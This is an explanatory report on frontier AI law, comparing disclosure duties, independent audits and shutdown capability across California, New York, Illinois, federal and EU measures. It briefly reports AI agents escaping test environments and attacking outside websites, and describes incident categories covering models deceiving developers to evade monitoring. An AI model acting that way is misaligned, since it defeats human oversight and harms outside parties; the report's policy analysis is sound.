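# AI regulation by public disclosure compared with regulation by independent audit and mandatory shutdown capability

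## The three requirements and how lawmakers have chosen between them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train them. Since 2024, lawmakers in several US states, Congress and the European Union have proposed or passed laws to prevent severe harms that these models could cause or help people cause, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. These laws generally apply to a *frontier developer*, a company that trains AI models using more than a legally set amount of computation, often 10^26 arithmetic operations. They can require the developer to publish how it manages the danger, let outsiders check this, or be able to switch its models off.

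### What each requirement means

A *disclosure duty* is a legal duty to publish information or report it to an authority, without a duty to reach a given level of safety. The standard example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Under it, a large developer must write, publish and follow a *safety framework* that describes how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. It must also report any *critical safety incident*, as defined in the statute, to the state. The state does not decide how strict the framework should be.

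An *audit duty* is a legal duty to have an independent party examine the developer and report its findings. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024 that never became law, included one. According to the bill summary on LegiPlex, each developer would have had to hire a third-party auditor every year from 2026 to check its compliance with the bill. The developer would also have had to keep the unredacted report and show it to the state's Attorney General on request. This is a *compliance audit*, which checks whether a developer did what the law or its own framework requires. A *safety assessment* is an outside judgement of whether a model or its safeguards are safe enough, regardless of what the framework requires. The distinction matters in drafting because a developer with a weak framework can pass a compliance audit every year.

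A *shutdown capability* is a developer's technical and organizational ability to stop a model. SB 1047 would have required companies to be able to turn off the models they directly control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The phrase "directly control" excludes copies of an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer.

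A *shutdown order* is a government command to slow, suspend or stop a model. In November 2026, California's government proposed a power to issue such orders in emergencies when a developer cannot or will not contain its own system. The power to order a shutdown is separate from the capability to carry one out. A state might have the legal power to order a shutdown that the developer cannot carry out quickly, or it might require every developer to build a shutdown capability without giving any official the power to order its use.

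The term "kill switch" can mean either a shutdown mechanism or the legal authority to order a shutdown, and official usage has been inconsistent. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) uses it for a mechanism that developers would build and outsiders would test. Two months later, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, the governor's office was using it for the state's authority to order a shutdown. A statute that used the term without defining it would leave unclear whether it required the mechanism or granted the authority.

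### Disclosure-based and rule-based laws

The terms "disclosure-based" and "rule-based", which people often use to sort AI laws, are better understood as the ends of a range. At the disclosure end, the state requires only information. At the other end, it sets the standard, appoints someone to test companies against it, and can stop a company that fails. Most laws combine elements of both. SB 53 is near the disclosure end, but it also requires developers to follow what they publish and protects employees who report serious risks. SB 1047 was much nearer the other end, but it also required developers to send their safety plans to the Attorney General, which is an ordinary disclosure duty.

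Lawmakers tend to add audits and shutdown orders to disclosure requirements rather than replace them, for a practical reason. A compliance auditor needs a document to audit against, and an official who may order a shutdown needs some way to learn that a system may need shutting down. Drafters therefore have to decide which of the two to add to disclosure, and when.

### SB 1047, the veto and SB 53

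California has considered most of the options in under three years. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. It passed the Senate 32–1 in May and the Assembly 48–16 in August, and the Senate then approved the amended text 30–9, according to Bustamante. As the bill moved through the legislature, Wiener took advice from industry and dropped a proposed Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury. The bill targeted large models, particularly those that cost more than $100 million to train, according to *California Takes Another Crack at Regulating AI*. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024).

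Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and his objections implied that it was too broad in one respect and too narrow in another. He objected that it would apply stringent standards even to large models doing trivial tasks, because it did not consider whether a system runs in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. He also warned, as the Los Angeles Times reported, that a law aimed only at large and expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security". In a passage quoted in the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, he complained that the bill was not based on an empirical study of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. The Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) also emphasizes the state's stake in the industry, with 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

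These objections concern whom the bill covered and what evidence supported it, not audits or off switches as such. That may be why Newsom could ask for both measures two years later without retracting much of what he had written. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports that Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of companies whose decisions affect public safety.

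When he vetoed the bill, Newsom promised to work with outside researchers, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. The resulting working group circulated a draft in March 2025, and Newsom released the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), on 17 June (Governor of California, 2025). The report warned that powerful AI without safeguards could cause severe and possibly irreversible harms, but it did not propose a particular bill. *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*, a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, describes the report's central idea as "trust but verify".

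*Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that slogan most fully. Frontier developers hold much of the relevant expertise, so the law trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. The law also gives government bodies the means to check the companies' claims. The working group did not think disclosure was sufficient by itself, and its report favored independent third-party audits and whistleblower protections, according to Pasadena Now's *Newsom’s New AI Report Could Shape Legislation* (2025).

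SB 53, also Wiener's, adopted more of the "trust" part than the "verify" part. It requires the frameworks, the incident reports and the whistleblower protection, but it does not require an outside auditor to examine the developer. The California State Assembly called it "light-touch" and narrower than its predecessor. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, described it as a pared-down version of SB 1047, and Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

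Two other large states followed. New York passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe both as inspired by SB 53.

### California's second round, September to December 2026

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about auditors. As his office describes them in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they match the two kinds of outside check. SB 813 deals with *independent verification organizations*, private bodies that the state designates to assess AI systems and models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors who assess compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence and integrity.

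This pair gives California the beginnings of an auditing profession, but so far no state law requires frontier developers to be audited. The legislative summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists no duties for those developers, only for the state's Government Operations Agency, which must select and regulate the verification organizations, and for the organizations themselves, which must report each year. An early draft would have encouraged developers to seek certification by presuming, in personal-injury and property-damage suits, that a company with a certified model had taken reasonable care. The summary of the enacted law contains no such presumption.

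Newsom moved to close that gap within days. The background was a run of incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and attacked outside websites and companies. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes his change of position to the public alarm that followed. The executive order, which he signed on 18 September, gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on four possible changes to state law:

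- placing verification organizations on site at large frontier developers, for periodic audits and evaluations;
- independent verification of the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already have to file;
- a kill switch for frontier models, with a verification organization testing on an ongoing basis that it works;
- a wider definition of critical safety incidents, to take in loss of control.

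The same order shortened the timetable for the auditor laws. SB 813 gave the agency until 1 January 2028, but the order requires it to post the application criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027. Another deadline, 1 December 2027, appears to apply to the auditor registry.

The state report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* answers the four questions. The Government Operations Agency wrote it in consultation with the California Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, formerly of Google, Twitter and the White House; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study; and Rob Reich of Stanford. Newsom's office released it on 18 November. Its recommendations go beyond his questions. The state, instead of the companies, would set baseline standards, and developers would undergo independent testing throughout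 training, development and deployment. Developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. The state could also limit the use of AI to design further AI.

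The report's recommendations have no legal force until the Legislature acts. California currently has no power to order the kind of shutdown the report describes, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Newsom has also urged Congress to adopt the framework, or at least to make it a federal minimum that lets stricter state laws remain in force.

On 23 November Newsom said that his administration had drafted legislation, and he asked lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office. He explained that he expected his successor to finish the job anyway, but five or six months later, according to KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026). The new Legislature takes its seats on 7 December, which leaves it about two weeks of the 30 days.

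On 1 December, Newsom announced that he would issue an executive order the following week to let agencies begin administrative work on AI safety laws before they are passed. According to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026), he said that four lawmakers have drafted bills. He did not name them, though Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development and Senator Jerry McNerney one on safety standards and mandatory evaluations. A special session would allow the laws to take effect immediately, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, is more likely than Newsom to decide whether to call one. Becerra has promised to put standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority into law and, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges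 January Action* (2026), to move quickly. The more likely outcome is therefore a bill in 2027 that resembles the November report, though lawmakers have not yet voted on one.

The table is current as of early December 2026. The effective date for New York comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Measure | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Safety plans, yearly audit, shutdown capability | Vetoed September 2024 |
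| California SB 53 | Published frameworks, incident reports | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Framework similar to SB 53 | Passed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework similar to SB 53 | Enacted July 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | State oversight of auditors and verification organizations | Signed September 2026; the state has still to set up both schemes |
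| *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | State standards, audit duty, shutdown capability, shutdown orders | Proposal only |

### The case for each side

The best argument for disclosure is that it lets a legislature act before it knows which rules work. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma, in which a legislature that acts too early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave the public exposed. If a statute names a particular safety test and new models make that test worthless a year later, lawmakers must amend the statute. Under a disclosure duty, a developer can revise its framework and publish the new one. The burden is also light, since the company mainly has to write down, publish and follow its own practices. The published record also gives later lawmakers evidence on which to base legislation.

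Critics, however, object that disclosure leaves companies to assess their own work. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying that the public cannot expect the industry to "grade its own homework". Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* draws a comparison with medicines, where drug companies must run clinical trials under a framework set by a public regulator. Under a disclosure duty, the developer chooses which risks to study, which tests to run and what result counts as acceptable, and outside readers have little to check these choices against.

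SB 53 has a narrower form of the same weakness. CalMatters notes that the law requires reports only of incidents that involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. California law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk of a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers and hurts nobody, the incident may well not have to be reported. This is a serious defect in a law meant to produce evidence, but lawmakers could fix it by lowering the reporting threshold, without adding audits or a shutdown power.

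The complaint that developers mark their own work is harder to answer within a disclosure regime, and the defenders of SB 53 do not really try. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that the law should not be the last word and that California needs a stronger system of outside evaluation. They differ from the November report mostly on timing. They would use the first years of disclosure to learn what verification should look like, while the state's advisers would require verification now. Tech Policy Press argues for independent checks but raises a difficulty with mandating them early. Outside auditors depend on data and computing power that private companies largely control, so a law that requires an audit without securing access to both may produce little more than the developer's own account, endorsed by an auditor.

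## Deciding whom the law covers and which kind of duty fits the risk

Lawmakers have no way to measure directly how dangerous an AI model is, so they have to define whom a frontier AI law covers by something easier to count. They have mostly used the amount of computation used in training, the cost of that computation, and the developer's revenue, which each cover a different set of companies.

### What the tests measure

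Training compute is the most common test for deciding whom the law covers. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, a 2023 article from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, supports this test because compute correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model and is fairly easy to define and measure. The largest training runs also cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts small developers.

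The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. According to the California State Assembly, the cost was to be calculated at the average market price of cloud computing, so a company with its own data centers could not avoid coverage by reporting a lower internal figure.

The thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million coincide when one dollar buys 10^18 operations. As chips improve, a dollar buys more, and a run of 10^26 operations costs less than $100 million. A fixed dollar threshold therefore allows more compute over time, while a fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety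 Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law-firm alert from July 2026, counts only a handful of such models so far and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

SB 53 uses compute to decide which companies it covers and revenue to decide how much they must do, with no cost test. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the two tiers in its analysis of the bill as amended that September. Every company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must report critical safety incidents, refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers, and publish a short report on each model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. A company is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue the year before. Only large developers have to write and follow a safety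 framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. An earlier version set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and lawmakers raised it in response to opponents.

Illinois copied both tests, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the signed act includes them. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded final passage, divides the duties in much the same way but adds a yearly independent audit for large developers from 2028.

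The federal bill is narrower. The sponsor's July draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a system only if developing it took more than $100 million of computing at cloud prices. The company must also operate the system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. SB 53 and the Illinois act instead count all of a company's revenue.

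### Three invented developers

Suppose a dollar buys 2×10^18 operations. Meridian is a large technology company that sells access to its model. Quillon is a start-up that has raised $3 billion from investors and has just begun to sell access to its model. Openfield makes computer hardware and offers its model as a free download.

| | Meridian | Quillon | Openfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^27 | 1.5×10^26 | 3×10^26 |
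| Training cost | $500 million | $75 million | $150 million |
| Revenue last year | $90 billion | $40 million | $2 billion |
| Revenue from the model | $8 billion | $40 million | None |
| SB 1047 | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| SB 53 and Illinois SB 315 | All duties | Basic duties | All duties |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

All of the laws cover Meridian. SB 1047 does not cover Quillon, but only because its model cost too little to train; the model meets the compute threshold. Under SB 53, Quillon must report incidents but does not need a safety framework, because the revenue test counts only the previous year's revenue and excludes money from investors. Even if Quillon's sales grew a hundredfold this year, its additional duties would not begin until next year.

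The federal bill does not cover Openfield because Openfield neither hosts its model nor earns anything from it. If a cloud company hosted the model and earned $500 million from it, the bill would cover the cloud company. That makes some sense in a law about shutdown, since Openfield cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. If Openfield had trained an equally capable model with 8×10^25 operations, none of the four measures would have covered it.

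A revenue threshold is easier to defend for the duty to write and update a framework than for the duty to be able to shut a model down. The first takes staff, and a young company may have few to spare. But low revenue does not make a start-up's model less likely to need stopping, and the Kill Switch Act would not require Quillon to have a way to stop its own. The bill's hosting condition leaves another gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the bill might not cover an incident like the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, which began in an internal OpenAI test with an unreleased model.

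### Keeping the threshold current and honest

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes thresholds as a compromise between what lawmakers care about and what they can measure. That compromise goes out of date, and Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give OpenAI's o1 as an example. Released in September 2024, o1 improved by using more computation on each answer after training. Its smaller sibling, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that while progress came from ever larger initial training runs, regulators could follow it by tracking chips and energy, and could roughly predict what the next model would be able to do. They risk losing both abilities when progress comes from other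 methods.

Even counting the operations is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computation used to generate synthetic training data, or runs that crashed and were restarted. The Illinois text settles part of this by counting fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and reinforcement learning along with the original run. But if a small firm downloads Openfield's model and fine-tunes it over a weekend, the combined total exceeds 10^26, and the text could be read to make the firm a frontier developer. SB 1047 had an explicit rule for this case. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a fine-tuned model counted as a new covered model only if the extra training took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A drafter who counts later training should include a similar minimum.

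Lawmakers also have to decide who may change the criteria for coverage. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute figure after 2027, but not the dollar figures. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can recommend new definitions each year, but only the Legislature can enact them. The Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to revise its definitions every year by rule. In the European Union, the default threshold is 10^25 operations, but regulators may also consider a model's test results or its number of business users. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to commission a definition based on capabilities, partly because it expects the various legal definitions to diverge.

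A capability test would measure the danger more directly, but Ball and Ramakrishnan give a good reason not to use one to decide whom the law covers. If a company comes under the law by finding a dangerous capability, it has a reason not to look for one.

Compute figures are also hard to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that the EU's rules and the US executive order revoked in 2025 both relied on companies to report their own figures, with no independent technical way to verify them. Revenue is easier to check because accountants already audit it.

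### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose basing coverage on a company's spending instead of on its models. The law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. This threshold would reverse some of the results above for the invented developers. If Quillon spends $1.2 billion of its investors' money this year and Openfield spends $600 million, the law would cover Quillon but not Openfield.

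Much of Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument concerns risks that cannot be found by examining a model's properties. A company may guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Two models that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, where a failure of internal process can make a safe product risky overnight. A finished drug, in contrast, does not usually become more dangerous because of what its maker does later. They add that a company-level rule avoids the question of when an updated model counts as a new one, because the developer would report regularly on everything it is building or running.

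They consider two objections. The first is that a company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. But courts and bank regulators already know how to treat commonly controlled firms as one, and with so few companies at the frontier (five to ten in the United States, by their estimate), the trick would be easy to spot. The second is that dangerous capabilities may spread to cheap models made by companies far below any spending threshold. They admit they have no very good answer to this, but maintain that the leading companies would still need rules of their own.

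A spending test also has a measurement problem, which they pass over quickly. Their sample definition of covered research depends on whether a company aims at abilities comparable to typical human cognition, and a large company could argue for years about which of its projects qualify. The mixed design they mention looks safer on balance. Under that design, a model brings the company under the law, and the duties then apply to the company's conduct as a whole. SB 53 is already close to this. Its trigger is a model, but the frameworks it requires must address internal governance, cybersecurity and the company's own use of its systems. Adding a spending test as an alternative way into the upper tier would bring in Quillon and keep Openfield covered.

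### Preventing harm or paying for it afterwards

Once lawmakers have decided whom the law covers, they could set no safety duties in advance and instead make companies pay for the harm they cause. The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard comparison of these approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works better when companies know more than regulators about their risks and the cost of reducing them, because it lets the companies choose their own precautions. It also tends to be cheaper to administer, because courts act only when someone has been hurt. Regulation in advance works better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might do, or might never face a successful lawsuit.

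A firm's ability to pay damages affects which precautions it will buy. Suppose a precaution costs $20 million and lowers the chance of a $50 billion disaster by one in a thousand. It prevents $50 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. Meridian, with assets of well over $50 billion, would buy it because it would save the full $50 million in expected damages. Quillon has only $2 billion to lose, so its expected saving is $2 million and it would not buy the precaution. If victims had only an even chance of proving who was responsible, Quillon's expected saving would fall to $1 million.

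Shavell's comparison gives reasons for both liability and advance regulation of frontier AI. Developers know far more than regulators, which favors liability. But a biological attack could cause damage exceeding any company's assets, compensation cannot bring back the dead, and it may be hard to prove which model helped the attacker. The case for acting in advance is strong for harms of that size, and the small number of frontier developers keeps administrative costs down. Courts are better suited to ordinary losses that a solvent company can cover.

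By the same reasoning, a weakness of revenue thresholds is that they lighten the duties of the companies that liability deters least. Lawmakers may still want to spare small developers, for whom compliance costs are a heavier burden, but could require them to carry insurance in exchange.

Shavell thought the two approaches could be used together. SB 1047 combined them by requiring safety plans in advance and imposing a duty of reasonable care that the Attorney General could enforce by seeking damages. The Illinois text gives private citizens no new right to sue, but it preserves the duties and remedies that other laws already provide.

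### Regulating means, outcomes or management

If the state acts in advance, it can intervene at different points in a company's work. *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, describes three options. The state can prescribe the means, such as a particular filter on a chimney. It can set an outcome, such as a limit on emissions, and leave the method to the company. Or it can require the company to study its own risks, plan how to control them and follow the plan. Food-safety rules often take this last approach, requiring each plant to identify where contamination could occur and how it will prevent it.

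Their advice depends on what the regulator can know. If the regulator can measure the outcome at reasonable cost, it should regulate the outcome. If companies are much alike and the regulator knows what works, it can prescribe the means. Management-based regulation is for cases where neither condition holds.

Catastrophic AI risk is hard to measure. A developer that has never caused a disaster may be careful or merely lucky, and researchers disagree about which laboratory tests predict dangerous behavior in ordinary use. Methods for managing the risk also change too fast for an agency to prescribe them with much confidence. It is therefore reasonable for SB 53 to have developers write their own safety frameworks. Shutdown is easier to measure, because an inspector can ask a company to stop a model and time how long it takes. A legislature could set a time limit for shutdown and still leave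 the rest of risk management to the developer.

The weakness of management-based regulation is that a company can write an undemanding plan. ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. It also claims that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. SB 53 penalizes a large developer for breaking its own framework, but the developer may rewrite it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

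### Moving from principles to rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests a way to deal with this weakness over time. A principle might require frontier systems to be safe and secure, while a rule might prescribe the exact protocol for testing them. Rules are easier to enforce and make companies' obligations clearer, but they become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but create uncertainty and cost more to enforce. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how companies apply them, urgently building the government's expertise, and writing more rules as knowledge improves.

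They list the assumptions behind this plan and accept that a reader who rejects them might prefer more rules from the start. Two of the assumptions are in tension, because regulators are assumed to have limited expertise and access to information, yet to be able to judge whether a company's practices are adequate. That is plausible only if regulators can judge a safety plan more easily than they could write one, and if someone gives them the staff and access to do it. Without close supervision, a company regulated by principles can decide for itself what "safe" means.

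SB 53 does not quite follow even the first step of the plan, because it contains no general principle that frontier systems must be safe. It also has no procedure for turning good practice into rules, since the Department of Technology's yearly review considers only who is covered. Without such a procedure, the move to rules depends on a scandal or an unusually determined governor. A legislature that wants to start flexibly and tighten later should therefore write the later step into the statute, with a date and a named body responsible for proposing standards.

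### What disclosure needs in order to work

Disclosure requires the least of the regulator, but it depends heavily on readers. *Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, explains that someone has to notice the information, understand it and be able to act on it. The company then has to notice that people are acting differently and find it worthwhile to change. The book's best-known example is the hygiene grade that restaurants in Los Angeles post by the door. A diner sees a C and eats elsewhere, and the owner sees the empty tables and cleans the kitchen.

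A safety framework is harder for readers to use because it is long and technical, and because SB 53 allows developers to remove trade secrets and security details. Readers also struggle to compare companies. The Assembly committee warned that developers' existing model reports vary so much in depth that some models may look safer than others when they are not.

The largest difficulty with disclosure is that the customers who can act on it may not be the people at risk. A diner can protect himself by leaving a restaurant, but a person killed in an attack that a chatbot helped to plan may never have been its customer. A business choosing between two models will care whether they leak its data or make mistakes in its accounts, but it has much less reason to pay extra for the safety of strangers. Customers will therefore put little pressure on developers to reduce catastrophic risks, however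 well the law words the disclosure.

Other readers can still act on what developers disclose. An insurer can raise a premium, an employee can compare the published framework with what happens at work and report a breach, and the Attorney General can sue over a false statement. The confidential summaries of internal risks go to the California Office of Emergency Services, whose staff may understand them better than the public would. But SB 53 gives that office no power to make a developer change its conduct, so if a summary alarms the staff, they can do little more than pass on the warning.

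## Writing a disclosure duty

SB 53 makes some information public and sends the rest only to the California Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act divides the information in almost the same way. In the European Union, most of the detail goes to the regulator, and the public may get only a summary.

### What SB 53 makes developers publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must cover. The developer must describe which outside standards it follows, what thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does when a model reaches a threshold, and how it reviews those measures before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also describe how it uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a model), responds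 to critical safety incidents, and uses internal governance to make sure staff follow the framework. Finally, it must describe when it updates the framework and how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the developer's oversight.

The framework only has to describe how the company "approaches" each of these. A company could arguably meet the requirement on outside evaluators by writing that it rarely uses them.

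A developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow the framework. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a model. Release means making the model available to a third party, so a developer doesn't have to publish a report on a model that only its own staff use, however capable the model is.

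A developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information itself. It must keep the full text for five years but does not have to send it to anyone.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or, for large developers, about compliance with the framework. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time is not a violation.

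### What goes only to the state

Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify. The duty covers assessments a developer has made, and the act does not set how often developers must make them.

The act defines a critical safety incident as any of four things:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
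- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The last of these requires no injury, a point CalMatters' description of the law leaves out. It could cover an AI agent that hid its activity while breaking into another company's computers, but probably not one that broke in openly.

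The developer must report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the office only has to include the date, why the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use. The act does not require an analysis of the cause.

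Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must give the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with aggregated, anonymized information about the incidents it has reviewed.

California could receive even less information because of SB 53's provision on federal rules. If the office designates a federal reporting rule as at least equivalent to the state's, a developer can comply with that rule instead, and SB 53 does not require it to send California a copy of its federal report. New York has the same arrangement but requires a copy.

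### Who may speak up

The whistleblower chapter of SB 53 covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem, or punish them for doing so. The list of recipients does not include journalists. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

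An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that the report probably contributed to it. The company then has to prove, by the much higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, withholding each report from anyone accused in it.

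These protections are strong, but they cover few people. A product engineer who comes across a dangerous test result may have no formal responsibility for incident risk, and so may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects the engineer for reporting legal violations. But SB 53 doesn't require any particular level of safety, so a company can create a serious danger without violating the act, and an engineer who reports that danger may have no protection. A drafter could avoid this by covering everyone who works for the developer, including contractors.

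### How New York's law differs

New York's legislature first passed a stricter law. It barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it protected contractors and corporate officers as well as employees who raised safety concerns. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the March 2026 amendment removed both provisions and a yearly audit requirement, and replaced much of the rest with California's text.

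The amendment also narrowed the definition of an incident. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* shows that the earlier text counted a model acting on its own initiative, the theft or escape of its weights, and a critical failure of the developer's controls. Such an event counted even if nobody was hurt, as long as it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final act uses California's four categories instead.

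The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is still stricter than SB 53 in several ways. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second trigger stops a company from delaying the deadline by prolonging its investigation. For imminent danger, New York has the same 24-hour rule as California. A developer needs the regulator's agreement to send its internal-use summaries on a different schedule, and current state guidance sets quarterly deadlines, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

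New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" the ten topics. A regulator there could use those words to reject a framework that would pass in California, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* treats the two states' framework requirements as identical.

New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's financial regulator, can write rules to implement the RAISE Act. It can consider new reporting requirements, such as requiring developers to send it their frameworks. Large developers must register with DIGIT, name their main owners and contacts, and pay its costs. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research center at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the frameworks. California has no comparable register and gives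 its Office of Emergency Services no general power to add requirements.

The New York act contains a cross-reference error that other drafters can avoid. It exempts internal-use assessments from the public records law by citing section 1421, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. A court would probably apply the exemption anyway, though someone requesting the records could argue that it doesn't apply.

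### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets general duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how a company can meet them. CSET describes the Code as voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company may show compliance in other ways, and the Commission could start enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026.

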